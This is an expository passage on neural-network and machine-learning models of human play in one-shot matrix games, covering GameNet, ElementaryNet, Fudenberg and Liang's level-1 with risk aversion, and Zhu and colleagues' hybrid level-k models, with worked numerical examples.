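In GameNet every hidden unit holds a whole table of numbers, with one entry for each cell of the game. The first tables are the two players' payoffs, which the network normalises to a common scale. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming table by a single number, adds the tables together and applies a nonlinear function to each cell:

$$H_{l,i} = \phi\left(\sum_j w_{l,i,j}\,H_{l-1,j} + b_{l,i}\right)$$

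Here $H_{l,i}$ is table $i$ in layer $l$, the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ are single numbers, and $\phi$ is a function such as $\max(0, x)$. With weights of 1 and −1 on the two payoff tables and a bias of 0, a unit computes how much more the row player earns than the column player in each cell, or zero where she earns less.

Because one weight applies to the whole table, the number of weights does not depend on the size of the game. A network trained only on small games can therefore predict play in a large one. Using the same weight for every cell also leaves fewer parameters to overfit.

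On its own, this operation never compares one cell with another. The number in the top left corner of every table depends only on the two payoffs in the top left corner of the game, so the network could not tell whether a payoff of 10 was the best in its row or the worst. Pooling units fix this. For every table $H$ they produce two more of the same size:

$$H^{\text{row}}_{ab} = \max_{b'} H_{ab'}, \qquad H^{\text{col}}_{ab} = \max_{a'} H_{a'b}$$

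The first pooled table replaces each entry with the largest in its row, and the second replaces each entry with the largest in its column. The next layer takes both pooled tables and the unpooled table as inputs. Hartford and colleagues tried other ways of pooling, but taking the maximum gave the best predictions, and the network needs it to reproduce some of the known rules of behaviour.

Here is one pooling step on the row player's payoffs in the three-action game from earlier.

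| | Payoffs | Row maxima | Column maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 10, 3, 18 | 18, 18, 18 | 10, 25, 18 |
| **M** | 5, 20, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 25, 18 |
| **B** | 8, 25, 15 | 25, 25, 25 | 10, 25, 18 |

The row maxima are all the network needs for the maxmax rule, which recommends the action with the highest possible payoff. A hidden unit can put a weight of, say, 0.1 on the table of row maxima and zero on everything else. To get from a table to a choice, GameNet adds up each row and applies the softmax function, which is the logit formula from quantal response without the precision:

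$$f_i(a) = \frac{\exp(h_{i,a})}{\sum_{a'}\exp(h_{i,a'})}, \qquad h_{i,a} = \sum_b (H_{L,i})_{ab}$$

where $L$ is the last hidden layer. The row sums are 5.4, 6.0 and 7.5, and the resulting probabilities are 9.1% for T, 16.6% for M and 74.3% for B. With a weight of 1 in place of 0.1, B gets practically 100%.

Minimax regret takes one more layer. Subtracting each payoff from the maximum in its column gives regrets of 0, 22 and 0 for T; 5, 5 and 18 for M; and 2, 0 and 3 for B. A second pooling step picks out the largest regret in each row (22, 18 and 3), and the next hidden layer can use a negative weight to favour the smallest of these. Training adjusts GameNet's weights to fit people's choices, with none of these rules programmed in, so the network may learn one of them, a mixture of several or a rule that has no name.

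Each table in the last hidden layer produces its own distribution over the row player's actions. GameNet averages them with weights that are at least zero and sum to one:

$$ar_0 = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

This average plays the same part as the level-0 model in QCH.

### Layers that respond to the opponent

The action response layers imitate step-by-step reasoning. GameNet first runs its feature layers from the column player's side, with rows and columns exchanged, to forecast how a level-0 column player would choose. The next layer computes how well each of the row player's actions does against that forecast and responds noisily. Later layers respond to mixtures of all the earlier ones:

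$$ar^{(r)}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\lambda_l \sum_{j=0}^{l-1} v_{l,j}\,\tilde U_l\, ar^{(c)}_j\right), \qquad \tilde U_l = \sum_i w_{l,i} H_{L,i}$$

The superscripts $(r)$ and $(c)$ stand for the row and column player. The weights $v_{l,j}$ are a level-$l$ player's beliefs about the levels of her opponents, and $\lambda_l$ is her precision. The table $\tilde U_l$ is what she acts on in place of her payoffs. Since the hidden layers build it from both players' payoffs, it can allow for people who care about what the other player earns. The final forecast is a weighted average over the levels:

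$$y = \sum_l \alpha_l\, ar^{(r)}_l$$

Suppose the level-0 players in the three-action game follow the forecast above, with 74.3% choosing B. With the original payoffs as $\tilde U_1$, T then earns 14.8 on average, M 3.8 and B 16.0. A level-1 player with a precision of 0.2 picks B 53.6% of the time, M 4.6% and T 41.8%, up from 9.1% for T at level 0.

The response layers work like quantal level-k if $v$ puts all its weight on the level just below, and like QCH if the weights follow the true shares of the lower levels. Hartford and colleagues showed that GameNet can reproduce both models and all of Wright and Leyton-Brown's hand-written features, and that at very high precision it also covers the models' noiseless versions. It can also learn to skip step-by-step reasoning by putting all the weight $\alpha$ on level 0.

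### What the architecture cannot express

GameNet cannot represent every rule. For example, Hartford and colleagues mention that it cannot identify dominated actions, although a feature for doing so would probably be useful. The column maxima show whether some action beats an action X against a given move by the opponent, but X is dominated only if the same action beats it against every move. Two small games illustrate the difference. Each list gives the row player's payoffs against the opponent's four actions, and the opponent always earns 5.

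| Action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 10, 10, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 1, 1 |
| **X** | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 9, 0 |
| **Y** | 1, 1, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 10, 10 |
| **Z** | 0, 0, 9, 9 | 9, 0, 0, 9 |

In the first game, W dominates X because W earns 1 more in every column. In the second, no action dominates X. But in both games, every column contains a 10, a 9, a 1 and a 0, and every row that contains a 9 has two 9s and two 0s. So two cells with the same payoff have the same row maximum and column maximum, and this remains true after every further layer. GameNet must therefore give X the same probability in both games, however many layers it has.

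A person comparing rows W and X side by side would probably notice the difference. GameNet is not necessarily worse than the older models, though, because Poisson-QCH also makes the same forecast for both games. The opponent has no reason to prefer any column, so Poisson-QCH predicts that the opponent will play randomly at every level, and X then earns 4.5 on average in both games.

### How well it predicted

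Hartford and colleagues trained and tested GameNet on data from nine published laboratory studies, which paid participants according to their own choice and an unseen opponent's. They fitted every model by maximum likelihood and scored it by negative log-likelihood in ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. They compared GameNet with two versions of QCH, one with random level-0 players and the other with Wright and Leyton-Brown's four hand-written rules, which was the best-performing model at the time.

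A network this flexible can easily overfit, so it was trained with two standard safeguards, dropout and a penalty for large weights. Dropout switched off a random fifth of the units at each training step, so that no unit could depend too heavily on any other. Training lasted for up to 25,000 passes through the data.

Every version of GameNet with at least two hidden layers predicted significantly better than both kinds of QCH. The improvement was considerably larger than the one from adding hand-written rules to QCH, and it required no expert knowledge beyond the structure of the network. The paper's charts show the scores on an axis from 940 to 1,040. Assuming natural logarithms and about 1,200 decisions in each test part, even a gain as large as the whole axis would raise the average probability of the choices people actually made by only about 9%, so the improvement did not make individual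 choices easy to predict.

The architecture needed both depth and pooling:

- A network with one hidden layer of 50 units did poorly on the training data as well as on the test data, so it was too simple for the task.
- With two hidden layers, results improved as the layers grew from 20 to 50 units, but increasing them to 100 added little.
- A third hidden layer improved the fit to the training data and worsened the test results.
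- Without pooling, the networks could not even fit the training data well and did very badly on the test data. Turning off dropout helped, but they still fitted the training data less well than the same networks with pooling.

Hartford and colleagues chose two layers of 50 units with pooling after comparing candidate networks on test data, so the chosen network's score probably makes it look slightly better than it is. This can't explain its whole advantage over QCH, since the larger and smaller two-layer networks also beat QCH.

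Two hidden layers have not always worked best. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) retested GameNet on a larger collection of studies and found that networks with one hidden layer did best. However, these networks supplied the level-0 part of a Poisson-QCH model and were scored by squared error. The features may need less depth when another part of the model handles the reasoning about opponents.

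GameNet is accurate but hard to interpret, because it has too many parameters for anyone to work out from them how it explains human behaviour. Leyton-Brown and Wright put the number at more than 2,500. Counting each pooled table as a separate input, as the formulas do, gives nearly 8,000, compared with two for Poisson-QCH. The slides suggest that the older models' stronger assumptions may help them generalise more robustly, but a test on games from the same nine studies can't settle this.

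One referee also complained that the paper did not specify which kinds of games were in the data. A pooled score could hide differences between them, such as large gains in coordination games and none in games of pure conflict.

### The puzzle of the response layers

Hartford and colleagues then kept the two layers of 50 units and varied the number of response layers to allow between zero and three steps of reasoning about the opponent. Each extra step improved the fit to the training data but made the test results worse. The best network had no such steps, so in the terms of the older models, it modeled every player as level-0.

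This was hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence. Much of QCH's success comes from its levels, and without them it would predict random play in every game. A referee called the finding "very intriguing" and regretted that the paper did not relate it to the rest of behavioural game theory. The paper concluded that GameNet must get from payoffs to choices in a very different way from earlier models. It nevertheless kept the response layers in the architecture and described plans to look for better ways to stop them from overfitting.

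Overfitting alone does not explain this well, because each extra response layer adds only about fifty parameters per player, compared with thousands in the feature layers. If step-by-step reasoning captured something important that the features missed, the improvement should outweigh any added overfitting. So either there was little left to capture, or the features were already capturing it.

On the first reading, people do not reason in steps, and level-k and related models were a dead end. Those models would have predicted well only because their levels made up for a poor description of simple, non-strategic behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown's own results gave this some support, since the estimated share of level-0 players rose as the level-0 rules became richer. A neural network could be expected to raise that share further. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the experiments in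 which people explained their choices to a teammate, because many of them described reasoning in steps.

On the second reading, people do reason about their opponents, and the feature layers had learned to imitate that reasoning. The layers can do this because they receive both players' payoffs, and pooling lets them compare the opponent's actions with one another. The label "level 0" would then be wrong, and the network's estimate that nobody reasons strategically would not be evidence about how people reason.

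Better scores on held-out games could not show which of the two readings was right, because a network that imitates step-by-step reasoning makes the same predictions as one that contains it explicitly. To test them, researchers needed a level-0 model as flexible as GameNet's but provably unable to reason about an opponent. GameNet remained the benchmark for predicting one-shot play in these experiments until March 2025, when d'Eon and colleagues released the first version of such a model, ElementaryNet. Their experiments favoured the second reading.

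## ElementaryNet: separating strategic from non-strategic reasoning

GameNet may have predicted best without response layers because its supposedly level-0 part was already modeling how players reason about their opponents. D'Eon and colleagues proved that this part can do so. They then built ElementaryNet, which keeps much of GameNet's design but provably cannot model such reasoning. They tested it with and without a separate model of strategic reasoning, and it predicted very badly without one.

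### How GameNet can reason strategically

The proof gives explicit weights for GameNet's feature layers, which were meant to describe level-0 play. With these weights, the layers compute a quantal response to an opponent who plays maxmax, meaning that the opponent chooses the action with the highest possible payoff.

We can follow the calculation on the three-action game from earlier, this time starting with the column player's payoffs.

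| | Column plays T | Column plays M | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column's payoff if row plays T | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Column's payoff if row plays M | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| Column's payoff if row plays B | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Column maximum, $C$ | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Largest column maximum, $C^*$ | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Marker, $K = \max(0,\, (C - C^*)/2 + 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One pooling step produces the column maxima and a second finds the largest of them. The marker is then 1 for the column player's maxmax action, B, and 0 for the other two. (The 2 in its formula is the smallest gap between any two of a player's payoffs in this game, which is enough to push every other column down to zero.) The last layer uses the marker to erase the columns that the opponent is not expected to play:

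$$E = \max(0,\; U^{(r)} + 25K - 25)$$

Here $U^{(r)}$ is the row player's payoff table, and 25 is the largest payoff in the game. In column B the two 25s cancel, leaving the row player's payoffs of 18 for T, 0 for M and 15 for B. No entry in the other columns stays above zero. GameNet adds up each row and applies the softmax function, which gives T a probability of 95.3%, B 4.7% and M almost zero. This is exactly the quantal response, at a precision of 1, to an opponent who is certain to play B.

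The same weights work for every game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 25 and differ by at least 2, and similar weights exist for any other range and gap.

The construction in the proof has three hidden layers, and the best GameNet in Hartford and colleagues' experiments had only two. But the marker does not need its own layer. Setting $E = \max(0,\, U^{(r)} + 12.5(C - C^*))$ gives the same result with two layers and three hidden units, so a network with two layers of 50 units is more than large enough to implement this construction.

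GameNet's success without response layers is therefore not good evidence that people play non-strategically. This doesn't show what a trained GameNet does, since training may have produced something like these weights, some other way to imitate strategic reasoning, or neither.

### A definition of non-strategic behaviour

To build a network that can't reason strategically, d'Eon and colleagues needed a precise definition of strategic reasoning. Researchers had usually called a rule non-strategic if its description did not mention beliefs about other players. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) point out that the same behaviour may have another description that does mention such beliefs. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting a network with thousands of weights. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore looked for a property of the behaviour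 itself.

D'Eon and colleagues use the definitions from a 2022 revision of that paper. The first is a minimal form of self-interest. A model is dominance-responsive if there is some margin $\zeta > 0$ such that, whenever one action $a^+$ beats all the others by more than that margin,

$$u_i(a^+, a_{-i}) > u_i(a, a_{-i}) + \zeta \quad \text{for all } a \neq a^+ \text{ and all } a_{-i},$$

the model makes $a^+$ the most likely choice. (Here $a_{-i}$ is the opponent's action.) Maxmax passes this test and random choice does not.

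A model is then weakly non-strategic if it cannot be written as a quantal response to a dominance-responsive model of the opponent. A strategic player must therefore at least expect the opponent to favour an action that is obviously best for the opponent. The calculation above meets that standard, so GameNet's feature layers count as strategic.

Under this definition, even a classical level-1 player, who responds to random play, is non-strategic. She only has to average her own payoffs in each row, so changing the opponent's payoffs would not affect her choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown also count as non-strategic a player who solves every game as if it were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. This can take a lot of calculation, but the player never uses the opponent's actual payoffs to predict the opponent's play.

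### Squeezing two payoffs into one number

A strategic player needs two separate facts about each outcome: the opponent's payoff, to predict what the opponent will do, and her own payoff, to respond. An elementary model loses this separation at the first step. It combines the two payoffs in each cell into a single number, called a potential, and then works only with the table of potentials:

$$f(G) = h(\Phi(G)), \qquad \Phi(G)_{ab} = \varphi\left(u^{(r)}_{ab},\, u^{(c)}_{ab}\right)$$

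The potential function $\varphi$ is the same for every cell and every game, while $h$ can be any function, however complicated. The hand-written level-0 rules all fit this form. Maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret depend only on a player's own payoff, welfare on the sum of the two payoffs, and fairness on the difference between them.

In the three-action game, the payoffs are (5, 3) if the row player chooses M and the column player T, and (3, 5) if they choose the other way round. Both pairs add up to 8, so a model that receives only the sums can't tell who gains. Here are two games built from just these pairs, in which the opponent's move makes no difference:

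| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| **B** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

T dominates B in the first game, and B dominates T in the second. But every cell has a sum of 8 in both games, so the model has to give T the same probability in both. It therefore plays the dominated action at least half the time in at least one of the games.

Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes the wrong action worth 20 less than the right one. A player with a precision of 0.2 then makes that mistake only 1.8% of the time, whatever she believes about the opponent, and the rate approaches zero as the payoffs grow. The model that receives sums still makes it at least half the time. No quantal response with a fixed precision can behave like that across all games, so the model is non-strategic.

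The same trap works for any linear potential that gives some weight to the opponent's payoff:

$$\varphi(x, y) = \theta_x x + \theta_y y$$

With weights of 2 on a player's own payoff and 1 on the opponent's, for example, raising the player's payoff by 10 and lowering the opponent's by 20 leaves the potential unchanged. Because the function is linear, such changes cancel out at any scale, so an arbitrarily large loss can occur without changing the potential. If the weight on the opponent's payoff is zero, changes to that payoff cannot offset a loss, but then the model ignores the opponent's payoffs. A response to a dominance-responsive opponent cannot ignore them, because it has to change when a different action becomes dominant for the opponent.

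Averaging several elementary models does not help either. If one that uses the opponent's payoffs has a weight of, say, 10%, there is a game in which the average plays a dominated action at least 5% of the time. If none of them uses the opponent's payoffs, the average doesn't either.

Restricting the potential to one number would exclude nothing without a further condition, because one number can encode two payoffs. For example, 503 could stand for (5, 3) and 305 for (3, 5). Wright and Leyton-Brown call this "dimension smuggling", a term borrowed from information economics. Their definition rules it out by requiring $\varphi$ either to depend on only one player's payoff or, however large a gap is chosen, to give the same value to two payoff pairs that differ by more than that gap in both players' payoffs. Linear functions satisfy this condition. The potential $100x + y$, for example, gives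 503 for both (5, 3) and (4, 103).

This leaves a small gap between the theorem and the experiments, because the proof rules out strategic behaviour across all possible games, but not necessarily within a particular few hundred. For example, if all the payoffs in a dataset were whole numbers below 100, $100x + y$ would give each pair of payoffs a different value, and a powerful enough $h$ could recover both payoffs.

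### The network

ElementaryNet is a weighted average of elementary models:

$$f(G) = \sum_p w_p\, h_p(\Phi^p(G))$$

Each response function $h_p$ is a small network with the same tables and pooling steps as GameNet's feature layers, but its input is one table of potentials instead of two tables of payoffs. In the learned version, training sets the two weights of each linear potential. The fixed version uses four potentials: the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference. In most of the experiments, ElementaryNet was the level-0 part of a Poisson-QCH model, and the higher levels responded to it as usual.

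### Testing it on twelve studies

D'Eon and colleagues used 26,553 decisions in 366 games from twelve studies. Wright and Leyton-Brown had already pooled ten of these studies, and the other two were large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the games to a training set, 20% to a validation set and 20% to a test set. For each model, they trained up to 36 versions with different settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights, and picked the version with the lowest squared error on the validation games. They then judged the model only by that version's error on the test games. This procedure is cleaner than that of the original GameNet study, which compared candidate networks on the test data.

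A test set contains only about 73 games, so a model's error depends a lot on which games are in it. D'Eon and colleagues repeated the procedure for 50 random splits and looked at the difference between two models' errors on the same split. Suppose two models have errors of 0.10 and 0.09 on one split, and 0.06 and 0.05 on another. The errors vary widely, but the second model is better by 0.01 both times. Taking the difference removes the variation that comes from the games alone.

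Since all 50 splits use the same 366 games, each game appears in about ten test sets. The confidence intervals around the differences therefore reflect variation between splits more than uncertainty about how the models would compare on a new collection of games.

### Level-0 play with and without strategic reasoning

The first experiment compared GameNet's feature layers with ElementaryNet as the level-0 part of Poisson-QCH. It tested versions of both with one to three hidden layers of 10, 20 or 50 units. The best version of each had a single hidden layer, and their performance did not differ significantly. Both did far better than the baseline, Poisson-QCH with random level-0 players. So once a model has an explicit strategic part, removing the feature layers' own capacity for strategic reasoning does not measurably worsen its predictions.

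Next, d'Eon and colleagues removed the strategic part and let ElementaryNet predict on its own, with one, two or three hidden layers of 50 units. GameNet had done best on this test. ElementaryNet did extremely poorly, significantly worse than even the two-parameter baseline. The result also makes it unlikely that the network was recovering both payoffs from a single potential. If it had been, it could have imitated strategic reasoning and should have predicted better.

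Together with the proof, this is good evidence that people respond to predictions about their opponents, and that GameNet's feature layers could model that behaviour themselves. A more direct test would also run GameNet without a strategic part on the same 50 splits. The published experiments pair it with Poisson-QCH, so the evidence that GameNet does well alone still comes from the 2016 study, which used fewer games and a different score.

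D'Eon and colleagues conclude that iterative reasoning describes their participants far better than any non-strategic model. That goes slightly beyond the experiment, which tests only the non-strategic models that ElementaryNet can express. ElementaryNet's response functions, like GameNet's, cannot identify dominated actions, although a player can identify them from her own payoffs alone. A richer non-strategic network might close some of the gap with iterative reasoning, though that gap is large.

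The exact form of the strategic part mattered much less. D'Eon and colleagues replaced the Poisson distribution with freely estimated shares for levels up to 1, 2 or 3. The versions that stopped at level 1 and level 3 were statistically indistinguishable from Poisson-QCH. The version that stopped at level 2 did worst, though still far better than the baseline. This is hard to explain psychologically, because the level-2 version includes the level-1 version as a special case and is a special case of the level-3 version. Problems with training or selecting the networks seem a more likely cause. There is little reason in these data to prefer three explicit steps of reasoning to one.

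### Which payoffs level-0 players use

Leaving the opponent's payoffs out of the level-0 model would be an easier way to guarantee non-strategic play, but it makes predictions far worse. When d'Eon and colleagues gave ElementaryNet a single potential, fixed to the player's own payoff, its average error was closer to the baseline's than to the best model's. So people's choices depend on what the other player earns in ways that Poisson-QCH's higher levels do not capture.

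One possible reason is that people care about the other player's payoff, while higher-level players in this model respond only to their own. A player who predicts her opponent carefully and then gives up a little money to be fair fits none of those higher levels, and the model may well assign some of her choices to level 0.

The version with all four fixed potentials did much better than the one with own payoffs alone, but not as well as the version with a single learned potential. A learned potential can, for example, weight the other player's payoff a third as much as one's own, which the four fixed ones cannot reproduce exactly. D'Eon and colleagues suggest that looking beyond plain welfare and fairness might lead to better hand-written rules.

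### What the level shares mean

Every version of QCH with an ElementaryNet level-0 part put more than 70% of its probability on level 0, compared with 33% for the baseline. Wright and Leyton-Brown's hand-written rules had already raised the share to 58%. D'Eon and colleagues infer that most participants probably follow fairly rich non-strategic rules, and that the baseline has to describe this behaviour as imperfect strategic reasoning because its level-0 players only choose at random.

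Part of the jump may come from relabelling. The baseline's level-1 players respond to random play. This is non-strategic under the formal definition, so ElementaryNet can describe much the same behaviour at level 0. A Poisson distribution with 33% at level 0 has about 37% at level 1, for a total of 70%. The close match could be a coincidence, especially since a level-0 model that uses only a player's own payoffs predicts so much worse. Either way, the levels mean different things in the two models. A level-1 player in ElementaryNet responds to opponents who may already be pursuing high payoffs, as a level-2 player does in the baseline. This may also be why one explicit step of reasoning was enough.

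The share also doesn't show whether each person always reasons the same way. The same distribution of choices could come from a population in which 70% of people are always non-strategic or from one in which everybody is non-strategic 70% of the time. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same people across games. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, develops a model in which decision rules can differ both between people and within one person, and works out conditions under which choices are enough to identify those rules.

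A large level-0 share does not make the strategic minority unimportant, since the model predicted so badly without it.

How the level-0 players choose their actions is still mostly unknown. The weights of a learned potential show how much each player's payoff counts toward it, but the response functions that turn potentials into choices are still black boxes. D'Eon and colleagues propose studying how these functions behave in simple games, or restricting them further and checking whether the model still predicts well.

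The approach is also limited to games in which two players each choose once, at the same time. The definition of an elementary model depends on a table with one pair of payoffs per outcome, so researchers would have to work out what non-strategic behaviour means in games with several moves, chance events or hidden information before extending the approach to them.

A set of 366 games is small for training a flexible network, even when the games are simple tables. The networks with more hidden layers did worse, probably because they overfitted. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected choices in more than 2,400 games for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They also used a network to set the parameters of a quantal response model, and d'Eon and colleagues suggest combining that kind of strategic model with ElementaryNet's level-0 predictions.

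## A network trained on 2,416 generated games

GameNet and ElementaryNet predict play well, but their weights are hard to interpret as a theory of behaviour. Other researchers use machine learning to find where a simple theory fails and then improve it. In the largest study of this kind, Zhu and colleagues collected choices in 2,416 generated games and modified a level-k model until it predicted nearly as well as a neural network. They did this by having additional networks set the model's parameters for each game, so it is not obvious how much of its accuracy comes from the theory.

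### Finding the games where level-1 fails

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Fudenberg and Liang tried to predict only the most common choice in each game, which is easier than predicting the whole distribution of choices. They began with 86 three-by-three games from the experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown had pooled. Level-1 play, the best response to an opponent who chooses at random, was the most common choice in 62 of them (72%).

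Fudenberg and Liang then trained an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an action is part of an equilibrium, and the ensemble's prediction is the majority vote of its trees. It was right in 77% of held-out games. In 14 games the trees were right and level-1 was wrong, so Fudenberg and Liang looked at those for a pattern. People had preferred an action that earned slightly less than the level-1 action on average but varied less. An earlier draft of the paper gives this example, with the row player's payoffs:

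| | Payoffs against the opponent's three actions | Average | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 45, 50, 21 | 38.7 | 81% |
| **Y** | 41, 0, 40 | 27.0 | 6% |
| **Z** | 40, 100, 0 | 46.7 | 13% |

Level-1 predicts Z, but most people chose the safer X. Fudenberg and Liang therefore raised every payoff to a power $\alpha$ before averaging. When $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra cent counts for less as the payoff grows, so the player is risk-averse. With their estimate of $\alpha = 0.625$, the transformed payoffs average 9.7 for X and 9.3 for Z, so the model predicts X. This one-parameter model, level-1($\alpha$), was right in 79% of the laboratory games, slightly more often than the trees that inspired it.

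It does not correct every case. In another game, people preferred payoffs of 47, 51 and 28 to payoffs of 43, 91 and 11. The model predicts this preference only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.46.

### Generating games to break the new model

Experimenters choose laboratory games for a purpose, so a model that does well on them may do worse on other games. Fudenberg and Liang generated 200 games with random payoffs and had 550 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk play 15 each. Level-1($\alpha$) did even better on these than on the laboratory games, mainly because random games are easier, with fewer equilibria and more dominated actions. The change of participants mattered less, since level-1 was right only 68% of the time when Mechanical Turk participants played the laboratory games.

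To find harder games, Fudenberg and Liang trained another ensemble of trees to predict how often people would choose the level-1($\alpha$) action. They generated new games at random and kept the first 200 in which the predicted share was one half or less. About 40 people then played each game.

| Share of games predicted correctly | 86 laboratory games | 200 random games | 200 games selected to be hard | All 486 games |
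|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 63% |
| Level-1($\alpha$) | 79% | 92% | 41% | 68% |
| Decision trees | 77% | 86% | 73% | 74% |

Random guessing is right a third of the time, so the selection worked. The trees still predicted well, so people were not choosing at random in these games. In one game, a player's payoffs were 90, 30 and 45 for the first action, 80, 55 and 37 for the second, and 30, 5 and 70 for the third. The second action has the highest average payoff, but 72% of people chose the first. The game is symmetric, so if both players choose the first action, each gets 90, the highest payoff in the game.

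That outcome is a Pareto-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is better for both players than any other equilibrium. A rule that predicts such an equilibrium when there is one, and guesses otherwise, was right in 65% of the hard games but only 38% of the laboratory games. Fudenberg and Liang combined it with level-1($\alpha$). For each new game, two small trees estimate how likely each rule is to be right, and the combined model uses the rule with the higher estimate. It was right in 79% of all games, compared with 68% for level-1($\alpha$) and 56% for the equilibrium rule.

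The researchers used the trees to find the pattern, but had to identify it as risk aversion themselves. The idea has held up reasonably well, since Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that level-1($\alpha$) also predicted well in games from a later study by other researchers. The best-performing model still depends on the choice of games, and Fudenberg and Liang found it difficult to say which games matter most for economics.

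### Completeness

Predicting individual choices has a further problem. If people facing the same game choose differently, even the best possible rule makes errors, and a model's error rate does not show how close it is to that limit. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that takes the limit into account:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

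Here $E$ is the prediction error, calculated for random guessing, the model and the best possible rule. Fudenberg and Liang's survey *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories* (2020) gives an example from the 86 laboratory games. Random guessing gets 66% of individual choices wrong, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model 40% and the best possible rule 32%. The model therefore reduces the error by 26 of a possible 34 percentage points, so it is 76% complete.

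The researchers estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table that predicts, for each game, whatever most people in the training data chose. The same games appear in the training and test data, which is acceptable because the aim is only to find the limit. The method needs many choices per game, or the table will store noise.

Completeness also depends on which games are in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Poisson cognitive hierarchy was 68% complete on games without dominated actions and 97% complete on games in which the level-1 action had a large lead over the others. A high score may therefore mean only that the games were easy for the model.

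### How the 2,416 games were made

Zhu and colleagues wanted a much wider range of games than earlier studies had used. They limited the games to two players with two actions each, so eight payoffs describe each game. To generate each payoff, they drew an upper limit between 1 and 50, then a whole number between 1 and that limit. They discarded every game without a pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and sorted the rest into 142 types by how each player ranks the four outcomes.

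In most types, at least one player has a dominant action, one that is better whatever the opponent does. To limit the share of such games, the researchers took 3 games of each type in which both players have a dominant action, 8 of each type in which only one does, and 22 of each type in which neither does. This produced 1,208 payoff tables, or 2,416 when each table is counted once from each player's side. We calculate from the reported totals that about two-thirds of the tables still give at least one player a dominant action.

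In December 2023, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 games on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Everyone saw the table from the row player's side and faced a new opponent in every game. They received no feedback until the end, when they were paid a fixed two dollars plus a cent for each point from one randomly chosen game. They made 93,460 decisions in total, about 39 for each side of each table.

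The omission of games without a pure equilibrium is important because they would be a demanding test for any model of step-by-step reasoning. In these games, every prediction about the opponent gives the opponent a reason to do something else. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

### A classical model with a network inside

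All the classical models in the study are versions of level-k with quantal response and risk aversion. With two actions, A and B, the logit formula simplifies, and the row player chooses A with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta_{\text{self}}\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

where $\eta_{\text{self}}$ is her precision and $EU$ is expected utility. If she thinks that the opponent will play C with probability $q$ and D otherwise, then

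$$EU(A) = q\,U(x_{AC}) + (1-q)\,U(x_{AD}), \qquad U(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha}$$

Here $x_{AC}$ is her payoff if she plays A and the opponent plays C, and $\alpha$ sets her risk aversion. The formula differs from Fudenberg and Liang's but serves the same purpose. Her belief $q$ depends on her level $k$ and on the precision she attributes to the opponent, $\eta_{\text{other}}$. In the simplest versions, she assumes the opponent is exactly as noisy as she is.

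Researchers usually fit one value of each parameter to all the games. In the hybrid models, a neural network takes the eight payoffs of a game and returns parameter values for that game alone. The classical equations, which stay the same, then turn those values into a probability. The hybrid models therefore allow people to be more precise in some games than in others.

We can follow this on the example that the researchers use to show what participants saw, with the row player's payoff first:

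| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Suppose the networks return 0.1 for the player's own precision and 0.2 for the opponent's, and leave out risk aversion to keep the arithmetic simple. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who expects random play. For that opponent, C earns 11 on average and D earns 4.5, so at a precision of 0.2 the opponent plays C 79% of the time. Against this opponent, A earns the level-2 player 19.8 on average and B earns her 29.9. At her own precision of 0.1, she therefore picks B 73% of the time. If the network had returned 0.05 for her own precision, the forecast would have been 62%.

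Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce the squared error between the final forecast and the share of people who chose each action, so nobody has to know the right precision for a game in advance. The most flexible hybrid has a third network, which sets the proportions of players at levels 0 to 3.

The benchmark is a network that maps the payoffs directly to a probability. An ordinary feed-forward network is enough because all the games are the same size. The training data also includes copies of each game with the rows and columns swapped. Every network in the study has three hidden layers of 300 units, or about 184,000 weights, so the most flexible hybrid has roughly three times as many weights as the benchmark, the "black box" it is meant to explain.

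### The scores

Zhu and colleagues scored every model on held-out games, as a percentage of the plain network's improvement over random guessing.

| Model | Set by a network for each game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Level-2 with noise, separate belief about the opponent's noise, and risk aversion | Nothing | 86% |
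| Level-2 with noise and risk aversion | Own precision | 87% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | Own precision | 91% |
| Level-2 with noise, separate belief about the opponent's noise, and risk aversion | Own and opponent's precision | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, otherwise the same | Both precisions and the mixture | 97% |

The older ideas work well on a far larger set of games than anyone had tried them on. A model with one step of reasoning, some noise and some risk aversion, using the same parameters in every game, accounts for most of what the network can predict. Letting the precisions vary from game to game accounts for most of the rest.

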